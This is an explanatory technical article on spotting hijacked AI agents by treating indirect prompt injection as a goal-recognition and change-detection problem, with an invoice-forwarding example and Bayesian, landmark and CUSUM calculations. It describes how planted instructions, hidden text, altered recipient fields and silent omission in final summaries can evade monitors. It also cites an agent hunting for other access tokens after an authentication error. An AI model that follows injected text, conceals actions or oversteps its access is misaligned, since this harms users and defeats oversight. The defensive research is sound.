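# Detecting when an autonomous agent has switched to someone else's goal

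## How an agent's goal can be replaced partway through a task

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search an inbox, open files, run commands or move money. It carries out a task by choosing one tool call after another. Much of the text it reads comes from people other than its user, such as email senders, web page owners and strangers who commented in a code repository. Some of that text contains instructions, and agents sometimes follow them. At least some of the agent's actions then serve whoever wrote the instructions, often while the agent still delivers what the user asked for. Security researchers call the planted text an indirect prompt injection, and an agent that acts on it has been hijacked.

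Computer scientists have worked on goal recognition since the 1980s. A goal recognition program infers from an agent's actions which of several possible goals the agent is pursuing. If an agent were hijacked, the program would look for the change of goal in the agent's actions, regardless of how the text that caused it was worded. How much those actions can reveal depends on how the agent works.

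### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the design of OpenAI's coding agent, and most other agents follow the same pattern. A program around the model assembles a prompt, a single text that holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop can run for hundreds of calls, and it ends when the model writes a message without calling another tool.

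He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on defending agents, put the loop into two lines of notation:

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

Here $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ are the actions so far, $O_{1:t-1}$ are the results the tools returned, and $\pi$ is the model, which picks the next action $A_t$ based on everything in $H_t$. The agent is vulnerable because the tool results sit in the same context as the user's task, and an outsider may have written some of them.

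Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise the month's invoices. Six messages match. The second one looks like an ordinary bill from a supplier, except for a sentence stating that company policy requires the reader to forward all invoices to an outside address for audit. The trajectory, meaning the ordered record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls, arguments and results, might run like this:

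| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Status of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the inbox for this month's invoices | Six messages | Serves the user |
| 2 | Opens the first invoice | An ordinary bill | Serves the user |
| 3 | Opens the second invoice | A bill and the planted sentence | Injection point |
| 4 | Forwards all six messages to the outside address | Confirmation of sending | Hijacked |
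| 5 | Opens the other four invoices | Ordinary bills | Serves the user |
| 6 | Writes the summary | | Final answer |

The labels follow *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of synthetic agent trajectories with a label on every step. The agent was right to make the call at step 3, since the user's task required it to open that message. The step counts as the injection point because its result contained an instruction that the agent later acted on. An agent need not act on such an instruction immediately. It can read the planted sentence, work through the remaining invoices and forward them all just before it writes the summary, a pattern that Pinjari and Saint-Germain call delayed execution.

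Emails roughly like this exist. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on examples that the security company Barracuda described in October 2026, including an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI that would summarise it. Senders hide such instructions in invisible text, HTML comments or zero-width characters, so a person who opens the email may see only the invoice.

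### Why the model does not keep data and instructions apart

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that people had so far assumed an attacker would type malicious prompts directly into the model. Once an application fetches web pages or emails by itself, the attacker can put the prompt in text the application will retrieve. They demonstrated this on the Bing chatbot of the time and on test applications built on GPT-4, and compared reading untrusted text to executing arbitrary code.

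SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has a solution. An attacker types a database command into an input such as a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the input in a way that the database engine can never interpret as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that operation separates commands from information. David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges can trick into using them. In the invoice example, the agent has full access to the user's mailbox,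 and the sender of the second invoice has none.

Developers use tags in the prompt to separate the user's words from tool output, and training is supposed to make the model give the user's words more authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how those tags affect the model's internal activity. They trained small classifiers on that activity while the model read identical passages in different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then gave the models text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output, the style outweighed the tag, and the classifiers mostly identified the text as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

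So researchers measure the separation between instructions and data as a matter of degree. *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on building the separation into a model's architecture, uses a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to one part of the pair, and a model scores well if it executes the added instruction when it is in the instruction part but not when it is in the data.

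OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the known attempts to make ChatGPT leak a user's information fail because the model refuses. The most effective attempts now resemble the scams people use on office staff. One email from 2025 looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but it included a passage telling the reader's assistant that it was authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. It succeeded half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, filters that screen incoming text usually miss such emails because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company had already conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025), which is a good reason to monitor the agent's actions as well as the text it reads.

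### Extra calls and altered arguments

An agent can summarise invoices by searching and reading, so an attack that makes it forward them has to make it use a tool the task doesn't need. He and colleagues call this kind of attack control-flow based. It is the easier kind to defend against, because a defender could withhold the forwarding tool from an agent whose job is to summarise.

If the user also wants the summary sent to the firm's accountant, sending an email becomes part of the job. A planted line that gives a "new address" for the accountant then needs to change only one argument of a call the agent was going to make anyway. He and colleagues call this a data-flow attack and consider it harder to stop, because restricting the agent's tools doesn't prevent it. The sequence of tools is the same as in a run without the attack, so an observer can detect the change only by checking the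 recipient field, and only if they know the accountant's real address.

Some attacks need no tool call. The planted block in Barracuda's invoice email instructed the summarising AI to add a fake priority item that changed a vendor's payment details, in the hope that an employee would then wire the money. A monitor that checks only tool calls would miss this attack, because the harmful content is in the AI's answer. The defence by He and colleagues does not cover text-only attacks.

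### What the user sees

In the invoice example, the user receives an accurate summary with the right totals. Bolin notes that an agent's output also includes tool calls that change things, but the closing message is what the user normally reads. A hijack is silent when the closing message does not reveal it. The agent can stay silent without lying, by summarizing six invoices and leaving out step 4. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public attack competition that scored concealment. Their paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, warns that a compromised model may also invent a plausible explanation for what it did.

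The trajectory still contains the forwarded messages and the address. Most agent programs let the user open it, but Dziemian and colleagues consider it too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A monitor, which is a program or a second model, therefore reads the trajectory and decides whether to raise an alarm or block an action.

### Other routes to the same action

An agent's attempt to send a month of invoices to an unknown address looks damning, but quite different events can lead to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent. It gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, including prompt injection.

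An agent can also be overeager, working on the user's task but taking a step the user would not have approved. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The email agent might see in old threads that the user usually sends invoices to an outside bookkeeper, and then send them without being asked. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a private test copy or picking the wrong Anna from the address book. Finally, a misaligned model would forward the invoices in pursuit of a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

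Anthropic's remedy in all four cases is to block the action, which makes sense for a gatekeeper. Someone who has to clean up afterwards needs to know more. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that an operator who locates the injection knows which steps to undo and which source to stop trusting. If the agent was merely overeager, there is no injection to find.

Goal recognition would not catch an overeager agent, because that agent is still pursuing the user's goal. A monitor that checked only whose goal the agent was serving would correctly identify the goal as the user's and would not flag what the agent did with the invoices. A practical monitor probably also has to check whether the user authorised each action.

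A detector should not report a hijack when the agent reads the planted sentence, declines to follow it and finishes the summary. The trajectory contains an attack, but the agent's goal hasn't changed. Pinjari and Saint-Germain label such steps "failed injection" because a detector that only reacts to suspicious text would mistake the attempt for a success.

The other is a legitimate change of plan. For example, the fourth invoice might read "please disregard this bill, the corrected one is in my next email". This is a third party's instruction in the body of an email, and a competent agent follows it. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite earlier work which found that most third-party instructions in practice are benign and helpful. Users also hand over decisions on purpose. In an example from He and colleagues, a user wants a message sent to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise.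 The page's language may properly determine which of them gets the message, but an email to Carol would still be a hijack. They set aside the extreme case, a request to complete every item on a to-do list that an attacker can edit, because the user has authorised whatever the list contains.

The difference between these cases is often a fact about the user's surroundings. Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that an observer can tell whom an action serves only by checking it against the "world", their term for the user's identity, organisation and contacts. In one of their trajectories, an agent looks up loan fees, reads a fake policy notice and registers a payee whose address imitates the bank's domain. In another, an email thread contains a request to forward a document to an audit mailbox that belongs to the user's own company. The wording is similar, but only the first is an attack. Their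 simplest check flags a recipient who is missing from the user's contacts and also has an unfamiliar domain. This check is rough and would wrongly flag a genuine auditor from a newly hired outside firm.

### The question as goal recognition

A goal recogniser needs observations and a list of candidate goals, and someone has to decide what form its answer should take.

The observations are the steps of the trajectory, though designers differ on how many of them a monitor should see. Pinjari and Saint-Germain let the defender read everything, including the agent's reasoning. Anthropic shows its monitor only the user's messages and the tool calls. It leaves out the agent's reasoning, which might persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and the tool results, through which hostile text enters.

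In the invoice example, the agent's goal could be to summarise the invoices or to send them to the outside address. Steps 1 to 3 barely distinguish between these goals, because a thief would also begin by finding and opening the invoices. Step 4 is the first action that fits one goal far better than the other. Outside a worked example, the defender does not know the second goal in advance, because the attacker chooses it. The observer may have to compare "the user's task" with "something else", and it is hard to predict what an agent pursuing "something else" will do next.

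The simplest task is detection, which gives a yes or no for the whole trajectory. Pinjari and Saint-Germain define the correct answer as yes if at least one step is hijacked. Localisation identifies the injection point and the exact set of hijacked steps, which here means step 3 and step 4. A recogniser can also give a probability for each candidate goal and revise it after every step, which would let a monitor intervene before the invoices are sent.

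Two error rates measure how well such a monitor works. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions or trajectories that it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of hijacked or unauthorised ones that it misses. Both rates depend on whether they count actions or trajectories. Suppose step 4 is the only hijacked step and the monitor flags only step 5. It has caught the hijacked trajectory, but counted by action it has made one false negative and one false positive. The rates depend equally on what the monitor is supposed to catch. If it lets an overeager agent send the invoices to the bookkeeper, Anthropic would record a false negative, while a benchmark that covers only hijacks would record no error.

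## How a goal is inferred from a sequence of actions

A planning program receives a goal and searches for actions that achieve it. Goal recognition is the reverse, inferring a goal from actions. Researchers in both fields describe the agent's world in the same way, so a planning program can often do recognition as well. Conversely, *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) uses recognition to analyse the rules of thumb inside planners.

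Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, define the problem in a form that covers most modern methods. In slightly simplified notation, the recogniser receives

$$\langle M, s_0, \mathcal{G}, O, P(G) \rangle$$

where $M$ is a model of the domain, $s_0$ is the initial state, $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of candidate goals and $O$ is the sequence of observed actions. $P(G)$ is the prior, meaning how probable each goal was before the agent did anything. The output is a posterior probability $P(G \mid O)$ for every goal on the list. Some methods do without priors and return only a ranking, or the subset of goals that fit.

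The domain model lists the facts that can be true and the actions that change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Each action also has a cost, usually 1. In the invoice example, forwarding the messages might have the precondition that the agent has searched the inbox and the effect that the outside address has copies of them.

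A goal is a set of facts. The user's goal contains one fact, that the user has a summary. The attacker's goal adds a second, that the outside address has copies of the invoices. It still includes the first because a missing summary would give the attack away.

The observations may have gaps, so a plan counts as consistent with them if it contains the observed actions in the same order, with any number of other actions in between.

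### Matching against a library of plans

In the oldest approach, a designer writes down every plan the agent might follow, and a program looks for plans that contain the observed steps. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, worked out the logic of this approach with a library of four activities. Hiking includes going to the woods, hunting includes getting a gun and going to the woods, robbing a bank includes getting a gun and going to the bank, and cashing a cheque includes going to the bank.

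Suppose the observer learns that somebody got a gun. The library lists getting a gun as a step in hunting, but that alone doesn't imply that anyone who gets a gun is hunting. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so every observed step must belong to a listed activity. The person must then be either hunting or robbing a bank. If the person next goes to the bank, they may be robbing it, or they may be on a hunting trip and stopping to cash a cheque. Kautz also assumes that people pursue as few separate activities as possible, so the program concludes that this is a robbery. If the observer knows that there was no robbery, the program concludes instead that the person is hunting and cashing a cheque.

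Both assumptions cause problems when an agent is hijacked. A library for the email agent might have two entries, "summarise the invoices" (search, open, write a summary) and "send the invoices to the accountant" (search, open, forward). After the agent forwards the messages in step 4, the second entry covers all its actions, so the program would conclude that it is sending the invoices to the accountant. The agent actually has two unrelated tasks, but the preference for fewer activities rules out that explanation. The program also can't report theft if the designer wrote no entry for it.

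Kautz acknowledged this restriction and recommended the approach for stereotyped behaviour, where someone can list every way of achieving a goal beforehand. Later libraries store plans more compactly, as hierarchies of tasks or as grammars that a program can use to parse a sequence of actions. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) still counts plan libraries as one of the two main families of method. But Pattison and Long point out in *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* that nobody can store every valid plan for a non-trivial problem. A larger library also makes the program slower.

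### Comparing the cost of two plans

In 2009 Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the plan library with a planner, which constructs plans from the domain model as needed. Their first version kept a goal on the list if at least one optimal plan for it contained the observed actions. A single wasteful step could therefore eliminate every goal, including the right one. Their 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, introduced a version that estimates the probability of each goal, and many later methods build on it.

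For each candidate goal, the planner solves two problems. It finds the cheapest plan that achieves the goal and includes the observed actions, and the cheapest plan that achieves the goal without including all of them in that order. The recogniser then takes the difference in cost:

$$D(G,O) = c(G, O) - c(G, \bar{O})$$

Here $\bar{O}$ stands for "not $O$". $D$ is negative if avoiding the observed actions would cost the agent extra, and positive if the observed actions are a detour. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost, so that $P(O \mid G)$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta c(G,O)}$ and $P(\bar{O} \mid G)$ to $e^{-\beta c(G,\bar{O})}$. The two probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

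$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta D(G,O)}}$$

The positive number $\beta$ expresses how strongly the observer expects the agent to avoid unnecessary steps. When $\beta = 1$, the likelihood is 0.95 if avoiding the observed actions would add three steps ($D = -3$), and 0.12 if the observed actions are a two-step detour ($D = 2$). Bayes' rule then multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior and rescales the results to sum to 1.

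Ramírez and Geffner use an example to justify comparing with a plan that avoids the observations rather than with the optimal plan overall. An agent on a grid first moves up. Three possible goals lie above it, one straight ahead and one to either side. Moving up is on an optimal route to all three, so comparing with the optimal plan would not distinguish them. But an agent heading for a goal at the side could equally well have started sideways. Only the goal straight ahead makes the upward move necessary, so only that goal has a negative $D$, and it comes out as the most probable.

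E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith work through a similar case in *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates*. Reaching one goal costs 2 with the observed action and 4 without it, so $D = -2$ and the likelihood is 0.88. Another goal has an equally short route that avoids the action, so its likelihood is 0.5. They find this difference somewhat counterintuitive and expect it to be rare, since most goals have several lowest-cost plans.

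A larger example shows how the method handles inefficient paths. An agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, along a path that does not fit an optimal route to any of them. The 2009 version would have rejected all six. After six steps, the path amounts to a detour of about 3.2 for goal A and about 0.8 for goal C. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are 0.04 and 0.30, so C is well ahead of A, but neither is ruled out. The agent is actually heading to E, which becomes the single most probable goal by step 11.

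An ordinary planner does not take observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner encode them in the domain model. For each observed action, they add a fact that becomes true only if the agent takes that action after all the earlier observed ones. The recogniser then adds the last of these facts to the goal to get a plan that includes all the observed actions in order, or requires that fact to be false to get a plan that does not.

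The planner has to run twice for every candidate goal. E-Martín and colleagues reported waits of 15 to 30 minutes even on relatively simple problems, and they replaced the planner with quick cost estimates. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved that the recogniser can nearly always use the lowest cost of reaching the goal, $c(G)$, in place of $c(G,\bar{O})$, which took less than half the time in route-planning problems. The answers differ only if the observations fit a lowest-cost route to each of several goals and fit every lowest-cost route to one of them, as in the grid example with the upward move.

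The formula also ignores how many plans there are. If four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and one of them contains the observed actions, one would expect a likelihood of about 0.25. The formula gives 0.5, because it compares only the best plan that contains the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner consider this reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans are unique or differ in cost.

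For the invoices, the result depends mostly on the step costs. Suppose every step has a cost of 1. Summarising takes eight steps, which are searching, opening six messages and writing the summary. The shortest way to finish the user's task with the forwarding included takes nine steps, compared with eight without it, so $D = 1$ and the likelihood is 0.27. The attacker's goal takes nine steps either way, because the agent could have forwarded the messages at some other point, so $D = 0$ and the likelihood is 0.5.

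The action is therefore less than twice as probable under the attacker's goal as under the user's goal. The planner treats mailing a month of invoices to a stranger as one superfluous step, the same as opening a message twice. If the designer raises the penalty for forwarding to an outside address from 1 to 6, the likelihood under the user's goal drops to 0.0025, while the likelihood under the attacker's goal stays at 0.5. So the method can treat the action as suspicious only after someone has assigned it a higher penalty.

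### Counting landmarks

A recogniser can avoid most of this planning by using landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that achieves the goal, or an action that every such plan must include. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, extract the landmarks of each candidate goal once and then count how many the agent has reached.

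To test whether a fact is a landmark, the program deletes all actions that produce it and checks whether the goal is still reachable. It runs this check on a simplified version of the problem, in which actions never make a fact false, because that version is quick to solve. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so most programs find only a subset.

In the paper's example, an agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower spelling RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees the agent lift E off A and put it on D. The agent has now reached 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so the program picks RED. The margin is small, partly because three of the six landmarks counted for RED were true before the agent moved. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) found in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* that recognition improves if the program leaves such landmarks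 out.

Pereira and colleagues also devised a score that gives more weight to distinctive landmarks. Each landmark's weight is 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that require it. "R is on E" has a weight of 1 because only RED requires it, while "E is on D" has a weight of 1/2 because both RED and BED require it. With these weights, the scores are 0.58 for RED, 0.42 for BED and 0.44 for SAD.

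Landmarks also help when the record has gaps. If the only way to D leads through A, B and then C, an observer who sees the agent at C can infer that it has already passed through A and B.

Pereira and colleagues proved that if the observations are complete and free of errors, the true goal scores at least as high as any rival. Their theorem does not cover lists of candidate goals in which one goal contains another. Someone walking to the end of a corridor passes a door halfway along, and until they have passed it, the door will score higher than the end of the corridor on any measure of progress.

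The invoice example falls under this exception because the attacker's goal contains the user's. The user's goal has eight landmarks, counting the search results, the six opened messages and the summary. The attacker's goal has the same eight plus the copies at the outside address. After step 3, the agent has reached 3 of 8 landmarks for the user's goal (0.38) and 3 of 9 for the attacker's (0.33). The forwarding in step 4 raises the attacker's score to 4 of 9 (0.44), or to 0.50 with the weights for distinctive landmarks, which puts it above the user's score. But the agent then finishes the summary, and both scores end at 1. An observer who checks only at the end would have to know that a tie indicates a problem, because in an honest run the attacker's score would have stopped at 8 of 9.

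Landmark scores can only rise, and an action that isn't a landmark for any candidate goal leaves them all unchanged. If the planted text had told the agent to change the mailbox password, and nobody had listed that as a possible goal, the scores would have shown nothing unusual.

### Inverse planning

The fourth method comes from cognitive science. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wanted to explain how people read goals from behaviour, and they compared their models with the judgements of volunteers. They treat every action as a choice among the actions available at that moment. For an agent with goal $G$ in state $s$, each action $a$ has a value $Q_G(s,a)$, which is minus the expected cost of taking that action and then continuing as well as possible towards the goal. The agent usually picks the best action but sometimes slips:

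$$P(a \mid s, G) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_G(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_G(s,a')}}$$

If there are two actions and one is better by 2, an agent with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 88% of the time. With $\beta = 3$ it does so 99.8% of the time, and with $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random. Bayes' rule turns this model of planning around:

$$P(G \mid a_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \propto P(G) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, G)$$

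With only two candidate goals, the calculation is easier in odds. The observer multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each action, which is how many times more probable the action is under one goal than under the other. This method assumes that the goal stays fixed, although Baker and colleagues also built a version in which the goal can change between actions.

The sum in the denominator runs over everything the agent could have done, so what it didn't do is also evidence about its goal. For example, if an agent walks around a wall instead of through a gap in it, its goal is probably not just behind the gap.

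Ramírez and Geffner object that this approach requires a record without gaps and the value of every action in every state for every goal. The need for a complete record matters little for AI agents, because their trajectories normally have no gaps. The need for all those values matters more. Nobody can tabulate every state of a mailbox, so a practical monitor would have to estimate the probabilities another way.

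A simplified version of the invoice example, with three actions and invented numbers, shows the calculation. Suppose 1% of such runs involve the attacker's goal. The agent is as likely to list and read emails under one goal as under the other, but it forwards the messages to an outside address with probability 0.002 when working for the user and 0.5 when working for the attacker.

| Action | Probability under the user's goal | Probability under the attacker's goal | Likelihood ratio | Attacker's goal, posterior |
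|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1% |
| Lists the emails | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1% |
| Reads the emails | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1% |
| Forwards them outside | 0.002 | 0.5 | 250 | 72% |

The last figure comes from

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.002} = \frac{0.005}{0.00698} \approx 0.72$$

Only the forwarding changes the posterior, and the result depends heavily on the guessed probabilities. If only one run in a thousand involves the attacker's goal, the posterior after the forwarding is 20%. It is also 20% if the prior stays at 1% but the firm uses an outside bookkeeper, so an honest agent forwards messages outside with probability 0.02.

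The observer also has to decide what counts as the same action. If the attack only replaces the accountant's address with a false one, and the monitor records only "sends an email," without the recipient, the action is about equally likely under both goals and the posterior stays at about 1%.

The invented probability of 0.002 can be converted back into steps. Suppose that after reading, the agent can either continue with the summary or forward the messages. With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.002 means that an agent working for the user regards forwarding as about 6.2 steps worse than continuing, which is close to the penalty that gave a similar answer in the planner method. If an observer believes the agent is more erratic and halves $\beta$, the probability of forwarding rises to 0.04. The probability under the attacker's goal stays at 0.5, because an agent with that goal regards the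 two options as equally good. The posterior probability of the attacker's goal then drops from 72% to roughly 10%, since an erratic agent working for the user might have forwarded the messages by accident.

### Agents that behave inefficiently

In the planner method, the designer chooses $\beta$ beforehand, and Ramírez and Geffner's released code set it to 1. Masters and Sardina examined what happens when the agent is less rational than that value implies. They use "rational" to mean cost-sensitive and "irrational" to mean wasteful whatever the goal. If a cook's possible goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, peeling potatoes is wasteful unless the goal is boiled potatoes. Heating the oven is wasteful for all three, so an observer can call it irrational without knowing the goal.

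The 2010 formula becomes more confident in the favoured goal as the agent wastes more effort, when ideally its confidence would fall. In an example from Masters and Sardina, an agent walks straight towards one of three goals and then goes round in circles, returning to the same spot each time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the favoured goal has a probability of 0.42 when the agent first reaches the spot, 0.47 the second time and 0.48 the third.

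The 1 in the denominator of the formula causes this. Suppose two goals have $D = 1$ and $D = 2$, and $\beta = 1$. Their likelihoods are 0.27 and 0.12, so with equal priors the first goal has a probability of 69%. If the agent then wastes five steps, $D$ rises to 6 and 7. The 1 is now negligible next to the exponential, and the first goal's probability rises to 73%. Masters and Sardina proved that the most probable goal always becomes more probable when the extra waste is the same for every goal.

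An agent that zigzags causes a different problem. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gave one goal a probability of 0.98 and, about six steps later, gave another goal 0.99.

Masters and Sardina made two changes. They removed the 1, and they let $\beta$ depend on the agent's behaviour so far:

$$P(G \mid O) \propto P(G)\, e^{-\beta D(G,O)}, \qquad \beta = \left(\max_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{c(G)}{c(G,O)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

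The fraction is the length of the shortest plan for a goal divided by the length of the shortest plan that includes the agent's actions so far. It equals 1 if the agent has taken no unnecessary steps. Taking the maximum selects the goal for which those actions are most efficient. If reaching that goal takes twenty steps in total instead of ten, the fraction is 0.5, and with $\gamma = 2$ the observer uses $\beta = 0.25$. A larger $\gamma$ makes confidence drop faster.

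For the agent that walks in circles, the favoured goal's probability now starts at 0.98 and falls to 0.58 on the second visit, 0.43 on the third and 0.34 on the tenth, which is nearly an even split among three goals. The goals rank in the same order as under the original formula.

Masters and Sardina suggest that a very low fraction could also be a reason to inspect an agent more closely, perhaps by a person. This could help detect hijacks that take many steps, because an agent that pursues an unlisted goal should look wasteful for all the listed ones. But a hijack can take very few steps. If only the user's goal is on the list, forwarding the invoices lowers the fraction from 1 to 8/9, or 0.89. In a task of 200 steps, one extra call lowers it to 0.995, while an honest agent that opens ten wrong files lowers it to 0.95. So if every step counts equally, a threshold on the fraction would flag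 the honest agent before the hijacked one.

Masters and Sardina also note that many cost-based methods implicitly assume the agent acts as if nobody were watching. An attacker would violate that assumption too by including advice on avoiding suspicion in the planted text.

### What the observer must know beforehand

All four methods need a model of the domain, or at least of the plans in it. Ramírez and Geffner assume that each action has one certain outcome and that the agent and observer both know the full initial state. That holds for blocks on a table, but an email agent learns what the second invoice contains only when it opens it, and the contents may legitimately change what it should do next. Inverse planning can handle uncertain outcomes, but Baker and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that the agent could see its whole environment.

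A stronger requirement is that the list of candidate goals must include the true one. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) defines the problem so that exactly one goal on the list is correct. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a recogniser whose list lacks the true goal divides all the probability among wrong goals. If the list contains only the user's goal, that goal gets a probability of 1 whatever the agent does.

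Adding an entry for "something else" is of limited help. In the worked example, the observer knew what the attacker wanted, and so could assign a probability of 0.5 to the attacker's agent forwarding the messages. Suppose instead that the attacker is equally likely to want any of fifty things, and that an agent pursuing one of the other forty-nine is no more likely to forward them than an honest agent. The likelihood ratio for forwarding then falls from 250 to about 6, and the posterior probability of an attack from 72% to about 6%.

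Pattison and Long tried to infer goals without a list of candidates. In their program, AUTOGRAPH, any combination of facts could be the goal, so twenty facts give more than a million possible goals. To keep this manageable, AUTOGRAPH estimates a probability for each fact separately and multiplies them, which assumes that the facts are independent. It raises a fact's probability when the agent's actions bring that fact closer to being true and lowers it when they lead away from it.

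The starting probabilities come from the structure of the domain. Having a package inside a truck is an unlikely goal, since people load trucks to deliver things. AUTOGRAPH gives a high starting probability to a fact that no other action needs and that no action can undo, because there is little reason to bring such a fact about except for its own sake. Copies of the invoices at an outside address would probably qualify, since the agent can't recall a sent email, but so would every email the user asked for.

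## When a change of goal can be detected in theory and when it cannot

All the calculations so far have assumed that the agent keeps one goal from its first action to its last. A hijacked agent starts with the user's goal and switches to the attacker's partway through, and a recogniser that ignores this can miss an obvious theft. Suppose an email agent works honestly for 100 steps, each 0.9 times as probable under the attacker's goal as under the user's. It then reads the planted sentence and forwards the invoices, an action 250 times as probable under the attacker's goal. A fixed-goal recogniser multiplies all 101 likelihood ratios together. The honest steps contribute a factor of about 0.00003, so if the attacker's goal had a prior probability of 1%, its probability after the forwarding is only about 0.007%.

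### Letting the goal switch

The remedy is to give the goal a small chance $\rho$ of switching before each action. Albert Shiryaev analysed changes of this kind in the 1960s. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, give the update rule. If $p_t$ is the probability that the switch has happened by step $t$, and $L_{t+1}$ is the likelihood ratio of the next action, then

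$$\tilde p_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\rho, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_t L_{t+1}}{\tilde p_t L_{t+1} + 1 - \tilde p_t}$$

The left-hand formula adds the chance that the goal has switched since the last action. The right-hand one is Bayes' rule.

With $\rho = 0.001$, the probability that the agent has switched settles at about 0.9% over its 100 steps of honest work, because the new chance of a switch at each step offsets the evidence for the user's goal. The forwarding then raises the probability to 72%. In the short invoice example, the three steps before the forwarding fit both goals equally well, so the probability rises slowly to 0.3%, and the forwarding then raises it to 50%.

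A constant $\rho$ is crude for an AI agent because an injection can only take effect after the agent has read something an outsider wrote. An observer could set $\rho$ to zero until then and raise it each time the agent reads an email from a stranger. This requires knowing what the agent has read, but Anthropic's monitor deliberately leaves out tool results.

Shiryaev's model also treats the switch as permanent, whereas the invoice agent forwards the messages and then goes back to work. If the observer assumes that the goal can switch back with probability one half at each step, the probability that the agent is serving the attacker *now* falls from 50% after the forwarding to about 3% once it has opened the other four invoices. The probability that it served the attacker at step 4 is still 50%. A monitor that displays only the current goal would therefore show little sign of the hijacking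 by the time the user reads the summary, so it should also keep the probability that any earlier step was hijacked.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tested a switching model on a small grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The model sets the chance of a switch at step $t$ to $1/(t+1)$, so switches become less likely as the run goes on. In one run, a triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards another before reaching it. They scored each model on how badly it predicted the moves, in nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability and lower scores are better. The switching model scored 30.3, the same model without switching scored 92.1, and a model of the triangle as a simple device that reacts to whatever is in front of it scored 64.5. Without switching, the device model fits better than the goal model, so an observer would have concluded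 that the triangle had no goal.

The switching model still could not identify the new goal immediately after the turn, because several balloons remained possible. It identified the green balloon only once the triangle had entered the middle corridor.

### Adding up evidence until it reaches a threshold

A monitor has to decide when to raise an alarm, and it may have no good estimate of $\rho$. Statisticians have studied this decision since factories began to chart the quality of their output. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The monitor keeps a running total of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resets it to zero whenever it would go negative:

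$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log L_t)$$

CUSUM raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. On average, honest actions lower the total and hijacked actions raise it. Because of the reset, a long honest record cannot offset the evidence of a later theft. In the 100-step example, the forwarding raises a plain sum from −10.5 to −5.0 and the CUSUM total from 0 to 5.5.

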